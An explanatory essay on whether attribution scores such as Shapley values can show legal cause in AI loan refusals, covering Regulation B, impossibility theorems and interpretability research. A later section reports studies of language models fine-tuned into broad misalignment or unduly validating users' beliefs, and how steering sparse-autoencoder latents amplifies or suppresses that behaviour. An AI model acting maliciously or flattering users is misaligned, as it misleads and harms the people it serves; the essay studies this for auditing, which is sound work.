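A judge could accept most of these without knowing any calculus. Only path methods and weighted averages of them satisfy all of the first four. A path method adds up slopes along a route from the baseline to the actual input. Of the methods that use a single path, only integrated gradients, which follows a straight line, also satisfies symmetry.

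An expert who stopped there would mislead the court, because the axioms usefully exclude many bad methods but don't single out one correct division. Shapley values, which average over several paths, are also symmetric. They satisfy all five conditions and still disagree with integrated gradients, as they did for min(x₁, x₂).

People disagree about whether a method satisfies the axioms. Suppose a model adds two inputs, each either 1 or 2, and an applicant has a 2 for both. If 90% of applicants have a 2 for the first input and only 10% for the second, SHAP gives the first a score of 0.1 and the second 0.9. According to Janzing and colleagues, Sundararajan and Najmi see this kind of result as a breach of symmetry, because the model treats the two inputs alike. Janzing and colleagues disagree, arguing that the more unusual value does more to explain why the output is above average. Both views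 are reasonable, but Janzing and colleagues' view means that an applicant's scores depend on what other applicants are like.

One of the axioms, sensitivity, does support a causal finding. It implies that the model uses any input with a non-zero score. If the courier's bank insisted that its model ignored postcodes, a correctly computed +5 for her postcode would alone prove the bank wrong. The expert would still have to check how the software filled the gaps. Janzing and colleagues prove that the inference fails if the software used only values that fit the rest of the record, because an ignored input can then get a non-zero score. They note that the developers of SHAP had already changed one of its tools to avoid this. A score of zero also doesn't prove that an input made no difference, as min(x₁, x₂) showed for integrated gradients.

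### When several factors were each enough

The lender in the previous section refused an applicant with missed payments, debts and a short credit history, and would still have refused her if any one of the three had been absent. By the but-for test, no single factor in her application caused the refusal, which is hard to believe.

Padovan and colleagues point out that courts have other tests for such situations. One is the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which counts a factor as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without that factor. The missed payments were enough alone. The debts and the short history were enough only together. All three factors therefore pass the test, and all three also have positive Shapley values for the refusal.

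When each factor can only push towards refusal or have no effect, exact Shapley values pick out the same factors as the NESS test, including those that the but-for test misses. A factor gets a positive Shapley value if some group of other factors would lead to a refusal with it but not without it, which makes it a necessary element of a sufficient set. This seems the best of the theoretical arguments for attribution.

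This argument doesn't support gradient methods, because small changes in the inputs don't change the refusal. Even a positive Shapley value identifies a cause without showing how it worked. Two factors that each score 0.5 may each have been enough to produce the result, or both may have been needed, as the two small models in the previous section showed. An investigator can find out by removing each factor separately and then both together. The but-for test goes wrong when either factor was enough because it removes only one at a time, which is a reason to test combinations too.

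Attribution methods can credit a factor that could have caused a result but played no part in it. Suppose a lender's software refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy or a fraud alert, but checks for an alert only if there is no bankruptcy. An applicant has both, so the software never reads the alert. A program that always reads both entries would return the same decision for every possible applicant. Implementation invariance therefore requires the same scores for both programs, and Shapley values split the credit equally between the bankruptcy and the alert. Rerunning the software with altered applications would not reveal that the alert went unread, because both programs always return the same decisions. An investigator would have to look at the code or a log of what the software read, which is a good argument for the recorder that Padovan and colleagues propose.

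### Experts who ran no experiment

Courts often hear causal opinions from experts who have run no experiment on the case. A pathologist can name a cause of death after examining one body. In the self-driving car example, Padovan and colleagues expect an expert to work out from the tyre marks and the state of the road whether the oncoming driver was avoiding a hole. The expert doesn't have to restage the crash. If courts accepted attribution only after an intervention, they would require more of AI experts than of these other experts.

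However, those opinions rely on experiments that other people did. Engineers can brake cars at known speeds on known surfaces and measure the marks, which gives an expert grounds for interpreting a new mark. The equivalent for attribution would be studies in which researchers computed scores for similar systems, changed the inputs and checked whether the scores had predicted the results. The CFPB (2022), a US regulator, once asked lenders for something similar in a footnote to a circular on complex algorithms. It warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and said that lenders had to be able to validate those approximations, which might not be possible with less interpretable models.

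A crash investigator also has a good excuse for not repeating the event, but the courier's bank can rerun her application in seconds. An expert who relied on the attribution scores alone should expect the other side to ask why. The expert would have a better excuse if the bank had since deleted the model, but then nobody could compute new scores either. The scores would matter most if the bank had computed them when it refused her and kept them on file. US lenders have a reason to do this because they must explain their refusals.

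### Reasons for refusal under Regulation B

A US lender that rejects an applicant based on a credit score must choose the principal reasons to list in its letter. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary to Regulation B, describes two acceptable methods. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

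Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and requires 100 to pass.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Debts | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 100 | 40 |

Payment history comes first in the refusal letter because it has the largest shortfall. Ranking reasons by shortfall is a form of attribution with a baseline. The shortfalls add up to the 40-point gap, and for a system that only adds points, they equal the Shapley values apart from the sign. A lender can therefore meet a legal duty to give accurate reasons without rerunning the application. This practice is the best legal precedent for accepting attribution.

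The passage is still part of the commentary. The CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B in April and May 2026, but its summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, mentions no change to how lenders choose their reasons. The May rule removed reasons for refusal from the data that lenders report about small-business loans, which is separate from what they tell applicants. The April rule took effect on 21 July, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Two organisations that the center helps represent sued the CFPB in October for removing or narrowing three protections, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

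The CFPB's guidance on applying the duty to AI has fared worse. In a 2020 post, the head of its fair-lending office wrote that the rules had "built-in flexibility" for AI. The CFPB later added a warning that the post was incomplete, according to the law firm Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022). The CFPB's 2022 circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, was stricter and rejected a lender's failure to understand its own model as a defence. The agency withdrew that circular and the 2023 circular on refusal letters on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

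NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the withdrawal notice did not dispute the content of any of the 67 documents it covered. NCLC (2025) argues that lawyers can still use them in consumer cases. The duty to give accurate reasons remains because it comes from the regulation, but the CFPB has withdrawn its explicit instruction to validate explanation methods.

Even at its strongest, the precedent doesn't establish what a court needs to know about cause. If the applicant in the table had an average payment history, she would score 85 and the lender would still refuse her. The letter would still be accurate. The CFPB says the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from January 2027, a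 Colorado law will require banks to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them. The courier could learn from this data that the bank had used her postcode, but not whether a different postcode would have got her the loan.

The choice of methods is another difficulty. Changing the comparison group changed the main reason for about a third of the refusals that Sudjianto and Burakov simulated. A lender may have good grounds for preferring one group to another, but that choice can't affect whether an applicant would have got the loan with a better payment history. A refusal letter can reasonably support only the more limited finding that the lender scored a certain factor and that the applicant did worse on it than the comparison group.

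In some cases the commentary does require lenders to give reasons that reflect how the decision was actually made. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and then fails a loan officer's review, the reasons must come from the review. If one factor leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name that factor. The letter to the applicant with a bankruptcy and an unread fraud alert should therefore give the bankruptcy as the reason. A lender that relied on Shapley values would also list the fraud alert, even though its software never read it.

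## The case that only an intervention can show a cause

A refusal letter can truthfully name payment history as the main reason even if a better payment history would not have got the applicant the loan. People who take the stricter view of attribution think this is a general problem, because a score describes only the calculation the model performed. To meet the but-for test, they argue, an investigator must show that the outcome would have been different without the factor in question. That requires rerunning the model, or at least knowing enough about it to predict what a rerun would return.

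### Evidence for one kind of claim and not the next

Joshi and colleagues make the most general version of this argument, using Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual. Their chatbot that declines harmful requests shows why each step up needs new evidence. Let h be the model's internal activity at some layer, and let y be 1 if the model declines and 0 if it complies. If the activity predicts refusals, then

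p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

This would hold if the activity made the model refuse. It would also hold if an earlier layer detected something else in the prompt, such as violent words, and that separately changed the activity and triggered the refusal. In the second case, editing the activity would not affect the refusal. Both cases produce the same records, so more records of the same kind cannot show which one occurred.

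Setting the activity to a chosen value h̃ and counting refusals again does tell them apart, because it measures p(y | do(h := h̃)). But the result is an average over prompts, so it does not settle a single case, just as the average effect of postcodes in the courier's district does not. An engineer who has kept the prompt that somebody used to trick the model can run the edit on that prompt. Joshi and colleagues accept that a refusal would then show that the edit works for that run, but not that it works for others.

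They put gradient scores on the lowest level, with correlations. They also put the effect of removing a single input there, which seems too harsh, because removing an input and rerunning the model is an intervention, and it is the one the courier needed. They object that people use such local results to describe how a model behaves in general, and they propose averaging the effect over many inputs. An investigator who has to explain a single refusal may not need the general claim. Gradient scores are different, because they cover only changes too small to matter to a loan.

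### An audit of researchers' wording

Joshi and colleagues also checked how often researchers' wording goes further than their evidence. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of AI models, dated 2021 to 2026. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, gave each claim one rating for its method and another for its wording, following written rules and with some human oversight. For the method, reading a concept off a model's activity counts as association, for example, and replacing the activity counts as intervention. For the wording, "correlates with" counts as associational, "causally affects" as interventional, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual.

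Of the 185 claims with valid ratings, 99 (53.5%) had wording that a reader could take as stronger than the evidence. Without the cases that depended only on conventional phrasing, the share was 47%.

These figures are uncertain. When seven AI models rated the same claims from a fixed prompt, the share ranged from 34% to 66%, and Opus 4.5 itself gave 42%. The rating rules also count "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although the paper's checklist for researchers classifies "X encodes Y" as an association. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy, because they measured only how a reader might interpret the words.

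The breakdown is more informative about attribution than the total. Most of the claims, 150 of them, rested on interventions, and the typical fault was to call a component the only mechanism after showing that it was one of possibly several. Only 36 rested on observation, and at least 23 of those used counterfactual language, which is two levels above what observation supports. So a judge who reads in an expert report that part of a model "represents deception" should ask what the expert changed to find out.

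### No better than a coin toss

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) formalizes a similar worry as a theorem. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. It does not cover plain gradients because they are not complete.

Suppose two models predict risk from debts alone, and the courier owes €9,000 against an average of €5,000. In model A, the risk rises by half a point for every €1,000. In model B, it rises by three points between €5,000 and €8,000, then falls by one point between €8,000 and €9,000. Both models put her two points above the average applicant, so every complete method gives her debts a score of +2 in both. If she pays off €500, her risk falls by a quarter of a point in model A and rises by half a point in model B.

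The score shows what the model would return if she owed €5,000, but not what it would return if she owed €8,500. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because it lets someone work out how the scores change when a piece like model B is added to another model.

The theorem requires a class of models whose behaviour near the applicant can vary independently of their behaviour further away. Bilodeau and colleagues say neural networks easily meet this condition. A purely linear model doesn't, because its slope is the same everywhere. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the question is about.

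"No better than random guessing" describes how well an expert can tell, from the scores alone, whether paying off a little debt would lower the risk. Sensitivity is how often the expert answers yes when the true answer is yes, and specificity is how often the expert answers no when the true answer is no. Someone who ignores the scores and says yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%, which add up to 100%. According to the theorem, no rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee a total above 100% across the whole class of models. A rule may do well on a particular model, but the mathematics of the method cannot guarantee it.

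The theorem doesn't apply to repeated queries because they don't use the scores. Models A and B give different results when run at €8,500. If the question covers a range of small changes, the engineer can try a random sample of them. If 5% of the possible changes would raise the risk, a hundred random tries would have about a 0.6% chance of missing all of them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model directly, which can beat much more complicated attribution methods.

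### What an explanation rules out

Gradients have a similar problem. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask what someone learns from an explanation beyond the output itself. They start with all the models in some class that would have returned 14% for this applicant, then discard those that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models, taken together, can treat a random sample of other applicants in fewer ways than the original set could, and uninformative otherwise.

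By this test, gradients are uninformative even for models that are almost exactly linear. Suppose a model adds half a point of risk per €1,000 of debt, plus a ripple of at most a thousandth of a point. The ripple is too small to matter, but if it oscillates fast enough, the slope at the courier's exact debt could be anywhere from −0.5 to +1.5.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
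|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable models | Models whose slope is limited and changes only gradually |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a fixed depth |
| Some input that gets the other decision | Decision trees of any depth, all continuous models | Decision trees up to a fixed depth |
| The nearest input that gets the other decision | None of these classes | Decision trees of any depth, all continuous models |

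A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of questions, and its depth is the largest number of questions any applicant can face. The result for SHAP holds even if the model just adds up one tree per input, which ought to be the ideal case for SHAP. It also holds for any finite number of explanations, so a bank could not avoid it by publishing the scores of a thousand applicants.

The third row is a difficulty for the view that interventions solve the problem. An altered application that gets the other decision is the result of an intervention, yet it is also uninformative for complex models. It shows only how the model treats that one application. The nearest such application is more informative, because every application closer to the original must get the original decision. But Günther and colleagues point out that practical software searches for a close example without guaranteeing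 that it is the closest.

The courier's rerun would presumably fail this test too, because a random sample of applicants is very unlikely to include one with her exact details and a different postcode. Yet the rerun answered her question. The theorem therefore leaves the case for testing a named change intact, but it weakens any inference from one such test about what the applicant should do next or how the bank treats people like her.

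### Breakfast and diabetes

*cc-Shapley* raises a problem that rerunning the model doesn't solve. A doctor measures a patient's blood sugar to check for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast against instructions. In the paper's simplified version, blood sugar G depends on the carbohydrates in the breakfast, C, on whether the patient has diabetes (Y is 1 or 0), and on random noise U:

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

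In this example 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has no effect on who does. Under the formula, a patient with a reading of 130 has about a 97% probability of diabetes after a light breakfast (C = 30) but about 0.2% after a heavy one (C = 90), because the heavy breakfast explains the high reading. Shapley values therefore tend to give a heavy breakfast a negative score, as if it protected people against diabetes.

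Statisticians call this collider bias. Two things that have nothing to do with each other, breakfast and diabetes, become correlated among people with the same blood sugar because both affect it. The proposed correction measures the importance of breakfast after setting the blood sugar to a value instead of observing it:

E[Y | C, do(G)] − E[Y | do(G)]

Setting the reading by hand disconnects it from both breakfast and diabetes, so it is no longer evidence of diabetes that breakfast could explain away. The difference is therefore zero, and breakfast gets no credit.

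The paper finds the same reversal in a more complicated simulation, where a high body mass index gets negative scores for diabetes even though it is associated with a higher risk. But the correction requires a diagram of what causes what, which usually takes expert knowledge, and it assumes that no unmeasured factor links the variables.

The objection does not apply to an investigation of a model's output. A good diabetes model lowers its estimate when a heavy breakfast is added to the input, so the negative score describes the model correctly, and a rerun with a lighter breakfast would confirm this. Neither the score nor the rerun shows that breakfast prevents diabetes. Similarly, a rerun can show that the courier's postcode raised her estimate, but not that living there makes people default. Defending or attacking the bank's use of postcodes on that ground requires evidence about borrowers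 rather than about the model.

### An input that decides the case and scores zero

The computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues have spent several years constructing models for which Shapley values are misleading. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva 2026), a conference talk, summarises the results. In this work, an input is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the output, whatever the other inputs are. Otherwise it is irrelevant. This definition of relevance is close to the NESS test.

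One example in the talk translates easily into a loan model with two inputs. The model gives every existing customer a risk of 14% and checks for a guarantor only when the customer is new.

| | With guarantor | Without guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Existing customer | 14% | 14% |
| New customer | 8% | 32% |

The bank refuses anyone who scores above 10%. An existing customer with a guarantor applies, scores 14% and is refused. As a new customer she would have scored 8% and got the loan, so by the but-for test, her status as an existing customer caused the refusal. Her guarantor made no difference, because she would have scored 14% without one.

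To compute Shapley values, suppose that all four kinds of applicant are equally common, so the average risk is 17%. There are two orders in which to take the inputs:

- **Customer status first:** the average for existing customers is 14%, so her status contributes −3. Adding the guarantor leaves the figure at 14%, so the guarantor contributes 0.
- **Guarantor first:** the average for applicants with a guarantor is 11%, so the guarantor contributes −6. Adding her status raises the figure to 14%, so her status contributes +3.

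Averaged over the two orders, her status scores 0 and her guarantor scores −3. The scores correctly add up to the difference between 14% and 17%. But they attribute all of that difference to her guarantor, even though the guarantor had no effect and her status was the reason she was denied the loan.

Shapley values agree with the NESS test when each factor can only push towards refusal or have no effect. That condition fails here because being an existing customer raises the risk for people with a guarantor and lowers it for people without one, and the two effects cancel.

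Some people object that Shapley values and relevance are different measures and need not match. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that it is hard to see what a score of zero for a decisive input could mean to human decision-makers without misleading them. The zero is the average of −3 and +3, but a judge would not guess that, and would have learned a good deal more if the software had reported the two values separately.

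Marques-Silva blames the quantity that the software feeds into Shapley's formula, not the formula itself. One repair is to explain whether the decision stays the same instead of explaining the number. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, her status scores +0.375 and her guarantor −0.125. This ranks the two correctly, but the guarantor's score still isn't zero. A more thorough repair gives a set of inputs the value 1 only if it guarantees the decision, and then her status scores 1 and her guarantor 0. But computing this score requires establishing what the model would do under every possible change to the other inputs, so the score is no longer counterfactual-free. This lends some support to the people who ask for interventions.

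### Whether worst cases describe a real model

Defenders of attribution can reply that a bank refuses loans with one model, not with the class of all decision trees, and that a theorem about the worst model in a class may have little to do with the one the bank uses. Günther and colleagues themselves deny that their results make explanations useless, and they accept explanations as a rule of thumb for exploring data or finding bugs.

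How often the failures occur depends on how one counts them. Marques-Silva reports a check of all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one for at least one combination of inputs. Across all pairings of a function with a combination of inputs, about a million in total, this happens roughly one time in ten. The most extreme failure, in which an irrelevant input has the largest score, occurs in under 2% of the functions. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) works through one such case. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of inputs, but the proof doesn't establish how common the problem is. None of these percentages is an error rate for credit scoring, because banks don't pick their models at random from all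 possible functions.

The reply therefore answers anyone who cites the theorems as proof that a particular score is wrong, but it doesn't show that the score is right. For that, someone has to establish that the model is one of the well-behaved ones, which the score alone can't do. A lender whose system only adds up points can show the court the points. With a neural network, an expert would have to show that the output changes gradually across applications similar to the applicant's, and the obvious way to do so is to run the model on them.

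Attribution can fail even on simple models. The model with the guarantor is a tree only two questions deep, well inside the class for which Günther and colleagues find SHAP informative, yet SHAP gave the decisive input a zero. They describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) likewise argues that standard attribution can fail on extremely simple functions if they contain even one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring whole groups of inputs instead. Bilodeau and colleagues also anticipated the objection, and supplemented their worst-case theorem with an average-case result and experiments.

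### Evidence that falls short of proof

Another reply is that evidence rarely has to be conclusive. Mud on a boot makes it more likely that the boot's owner was in the garden, even though it doesn't prove it. An attribution score might likewise make it more likely that a suspected cause was the real one.

Bayes' rule shows what this would take. The odds that the input made the difference, after seeing a high score, are the odds beforehand multiplied by

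P(high score | it made the difference) / P(high score | it did not)

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 25% chance that the postcode decided a refusal. Suppose also that, for models like this one, 80% of decisive inputs and 20% of other inputs get a high score. A high score is then four times as likely for a decisive input as for any other, so a high score for the postcode raises the probability from 25% to 57%. If 80% of the other inputs also got high scores, a high score would be equally likely either way, and the probability would stay at 25%.

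In these terms, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for rich classes of models, no rule for reading the scores guarantees a ratio above 1. The ratio for a given kind of model may still be 4 or 40, but measuring it requires comparing scores with the results of interventions. Günther and colleagues leave a similar possibility open. Their framework counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty, and they suggest that future work could look at what it makes improbable.

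This reply refutes the claim that an untested score is worthless. A correctly computed non-zero score even proves that the model uses the input for someone, though perhaps not for this applicant. But the figures of 80% and 20% are invented, and an expert who offered a score as evidence of a but-for cause would need real ones. Even then, a probability of 57% would be much weaker evidence than rerunning the courier's application, which would leave almost no doubt about what the model returns.

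## The case for using attribution to choose what to test

The courier's application has four entries, so an engineer can replace each one in turn and hardly needs attribution scores to decide where to start. A large language model may contain millions of possible causes, too many to test individually. The middle view, that investigators should use scores to choose what to test and treat only the test results as proof, is most convincing for a model that large.

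### Two million suspects

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, followed this procedure at OpenAI to find out why certain models gave bad answers. The candidate causes were latents, which are directions in a model's internal activity that a separately trained network, called a sparse autoencoder, has learned to pick out. A latent often matches a concept a person would recognise, such as sarcasm. OpenAI's autoencoder has about two million latents.

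The team tests a latent by steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activity while the model runs, or subtracting one to suppress it. Another model then grades the new answers. An earlier OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), used 44 prompts for this. Even with one answer per prompt, testing two million latents would mean generating and grading 88 million answers.

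Wang and colleagues therefore tested only a thousand latents. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice, which also made it malicious on unrelated subjects, and they chose the latents whose activity rose most after that training. They steered the model with each latent at one strength, tried the best 40 at a range of strengths, and kept the ten that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly.

Choosing latents by their rise in activity can pick out ones that don't affect the behaviour. It also requires a closely related, well-behaved model for comparison, and an investigator may have only the model that misbehaved.

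### How one gradient calculation ranks them

Attribution works on a single model. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a bad completion one time and an acceptable one the next. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected pairs of such completions. For each latent, they wanted to know how much less likely the bad completion would have been with the latent at its average level.

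They measure this with the log-loss L, which is higher the less likely the model was to write that completion. At word t of the prompt, the true effect of latent i is:

ΔL = L(with aₜ·dᵢ replaced by ā·dᵢ) − L(original)

Here aₜ is the model's activity at that word, ā is its average over many prompts, and dᵢ is the latent's direction. Each latent needs its own run. For 35 pairs, or 70 completions, that comes to at least 140 million runs. The first-order approximation replaces them with:

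δ = −(gₜ·dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā)·dᵢ)

One backward pass per completion gives the slope of the loss, gₜ. Scoring each latent then takes only a little arithmetic, so 70 backward passes replace 140 million runs.

Suppose a latent is three units above its average, and each unit lowers the loss of the bad completion by 0.5. Its score for the bad completion is 1.5. If each unit raises the loss of the acceptable completion by 0.1, its score for that completion is −0.3, and the difference between the scores is 1.8. The researchers average these differences over the words of the prompt and over all the pairs, and rank the latents by this average.

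They warn that the approximation is "decent" only if the slope stays roughly constant between the latent's actual level and its average, and is poor where the output has levelled off. To simplify, they ignore how the autoencoder computes a latent's activity and measure only how far the model's activity points in the latent's direction.

### Steering with the top hundred

In the first case, a model trained on inaccurate health information had become broadly misaligned, and the researchers used 35 pairs of completions. In the second, a model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, and they used 148 pairs. In both cases, they selected the 100 latents with the largest differences in attribution, then suppressed each one in the misbehaving model and added it to a separate, well-behaved model.

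Steering with many of the 100 latents chosen by attribution changed the behaviour in the expected direction. For comparison, the researchers also steered with the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the two models. In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution could steer the models towards or away from the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

The same latent ranked first by attribution in both cases. Adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent on either list. (The 53% is presumably in percentage points, since the well-behaved model started with no misalignment.) The words most associated with this latent include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the researchers call it the "provocative" latent. Someone investigating why a model agrees with its users too readily would probably not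 have started with angry political writing, which is a good reason to screen every latent instead of testing only the plausible ones.

Results on public models also favour ranking by attribution. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, removed single latents from versions of GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Where the removal had any effect, predictions based on the gradient were right about its direction in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions based on how the latents' activity varied with the output.

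In an example chosen to illustrate the gap, Gemma continues the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method based on such associations ranked one latent first, but removing that latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised the probability from 35% to 40%. The gradient closely predicted both results.

### Causes that never get tested

If a latent in the top 100 isn't a cause, steering will probably show that, but nobody will test a real cause ranked at number 5,000. *AtP*, which recommended this kind of screening in 2024, therefore treats missed causes as the serious problem and false positives as a minor one.

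It identifies cancellation, in addition to flat regions, as a reason for misses. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later components, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, ten times too small.

Zhang and Wang found a cause that a short list could easily have missed. GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, components that move information between words. In a task where the model must work out who receives a drink, one head ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by attribution, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Such misses may be uncommon, since attribution correctly identified 19 of the top 20 heads on that task, and its estimates for latents in the same model correlated almost perfectly with their true effects. But GPT-2 is very small by current standards.

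Zhang and Wang also propose flagging potentially unreliable estimates with a score that compares the main error term with the estimate itself. In another small model, this score flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components in the process, and most of those were false alarms. At that rate, an investigator with two million latents would have 800,000 to recheck.

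Other checks require less computation. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, test a few well-chosen components and use the errors they find to correct the estimates for the rest. This works because a component's error tends to be similar across prompts for the same task. *AtP* suggests changing random groups of the untested components, and an investigator can use the results to calculate how large an effect the screening could still have missed.

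These checks can't help if the screening rule excludes the cause. Wang and colleagues first looked only at latents whose activity had risen. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) reports that the team then looked at latents whose activity had fallen and found one linked to the model's usual helpful manner. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1%, the strongest correction from any latent. The model had misbehaved partly because this latent was less active, which a search for unusually active latents could not have found. The attribution formula can find such a cause, at least in principle. If a latent is below its average and raising it would make the bad completion less likely, both factors in the formula are negative, so the score is still positive.

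The cause may also be missing from the latents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the latents in a larger autoencoder had no counterpart in a smaller one trained on the same data. Any ranking of the smaller autoencoder's latents would have missed them.

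Even a tested latent can be wrongly cleared if a backup takes over when engineers disable it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe attention heads that act as such backups. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that removing a single latent rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be tied to, presumably because other latents carried the same information. The paper favours steering for this reason, since adding a signal works whether or not there are backups, but it acknowledges that steering puts the model into states that do not arise in normal use.

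### "Can produce" and "did produce"

Steering shows that a latent can produce a behaviour, but an investigator usually needs to know whether it produced a particular completion. Dupre la Tour and Mossing chose their score with a similar distinction in mind. They write that a plain gradient finds latents that could push the model towards a completion, whereas attribution also takes into account whether each latent was active, and so estimates which latents did cause the completion. Their score therefore addresses the investigator's question but only estimates the answer, while their steering test directly measures what a latent can do.

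The 53% and 40% are indirect evidence about the original completions, because they come from adding the provocative latent to a separate model and grading its new answers. Suppressing latents in the misbehaving model is closer to what an investigator needs, but it also produces new answers and can push a latent well below its average.

Che and Li (2026) show in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* that the gap can be wide. They studied a latent in a small Gemma model that becomes active when a question names something the model doesn't know. They confirmed other researchers' reports that steering with this latent makes the model decline to answer. On 400 questions about unfamiliar names, steering raised the share the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%.

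They then changed the latent only at the last part of the name. Setting it near the top of its normal range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. Pushing it as far as the published steering does, beyond any level they had seen in normal use, raised it by 12 points. Their explanation is that a very large change can set off later computations that the latent's normal variation never sets off.

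A further test swapped the latent's values between matched questions about known and unknown names. Giving a question about a known name the value from an unknown one reproduced 12% of the usual difference in behaviour, and the reverse swap removed 7%. Neither figure was clearly different from zero. In another model, the same tests on a set of 147 latents for matching verbs to subjects gave about 95% in both directions, so the method can detect a mechanism that a model uses.

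A cause can also pass one of these tests and fail the other. One direction in a Llama model separates known from unknown names. Copying in its normal value reproduced 89% of the difference, but removing the direction eliminated only 7%. The direction was almost enough to produce the behaviour, even though the model barely depended on it at that point. Che and Li suggest that later components may have compensated for its removal.

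OpenAI's researchers could narrow the gap with little extra work by running the missing test, which their own formula for ΔL describes. They would return a latent to its average on the original prompt and measure how much less likely the original completion becomes. For 100 latents and 70 completions, this takes about 7,000 runs if they reset a latent at every word at once. They would also need to sample new completions after each change, because the model might write something equally harmful in different words.

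Even this would show at most that the latent made the bad answer more likely. The scores cover only the prompt, which both completions in a pair share, so the latent was exactly as active when the model answered acceptably.

### Reporting a lead that nobody tested

Sometimes an investigator has only the ranking, because the money ran out or the developer deleted the model. Lin and Liu propose a rule for researchers that would also suit investigators. Anyone who makes a causal claim should say that it is causal, explain what kind of evidence supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and say how the conclusion would change if the assumptions were wrong. None of the ten papers they examined closely had a section setting out its assumptions.

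If nobody had steered with the provocative latent, an investigator could still truthfully report that, of two million latents, it had the largest estimated effect on 35 pairs of completions, and that nobody had tested it. The investigator should add that the estimate assumes a roughly constant slope, a sensible baseline and an autoencoder that captured the relevant concept. The investigator could not report that the latent caused the completions, or that the other latents did not.

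OpenAI's steering results would let the investigator add that strengthening this latent makes a similar model misbehave. Someone would have to reset the latent on the original prompts before the investigator could say that it contributed to these particular completions.

Engineers have more freedom in an internal review. If they have only the ranking, they can suppress the top latent and check whether the bad answers become rarer. If so, the company has a useful fix, though it still won't know whether that latent produced the answer that caused the harm.

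## What courts, regulators and safety investigators count as a cause

Courts, regulators and safety investigators each ask for a different causal claim, so the same attribution score can be good enough for one and irrelevant to another.

The two small models from earlier are useful for comparing legal tests. Each returned 1 when both of its inputs were 1, and Shapley values gave every input a score of 0.5, although one input was enough to produce the 1 in the either-input model and both were needed in the both-inputs model.

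### What the but-for test takes away

In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, an English case from 1968, a night watchman drank tea containing arsenic and went to hospital. The doctor on duty sent him home without seeing him, and he died. The court found that the hospital had been negligent but was not liable, because the poison would have killed him even with proper care.

The judge considered what would have happened if there had been no negligence but the arsenic had still been present. The factor a court removes in this way depends on the legal claim, and attribution methods often don't score that factor.

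In a discrimination claim, the court asks whether the outcome would have been different if the characteristic that the decision-maker should have ignored had been different. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court said the but-for test directs courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The engineer did this by rerunning the courier's application with an average postcode, but someone who suspects that the postcode is a proxy for race would need to change more than the postcode.

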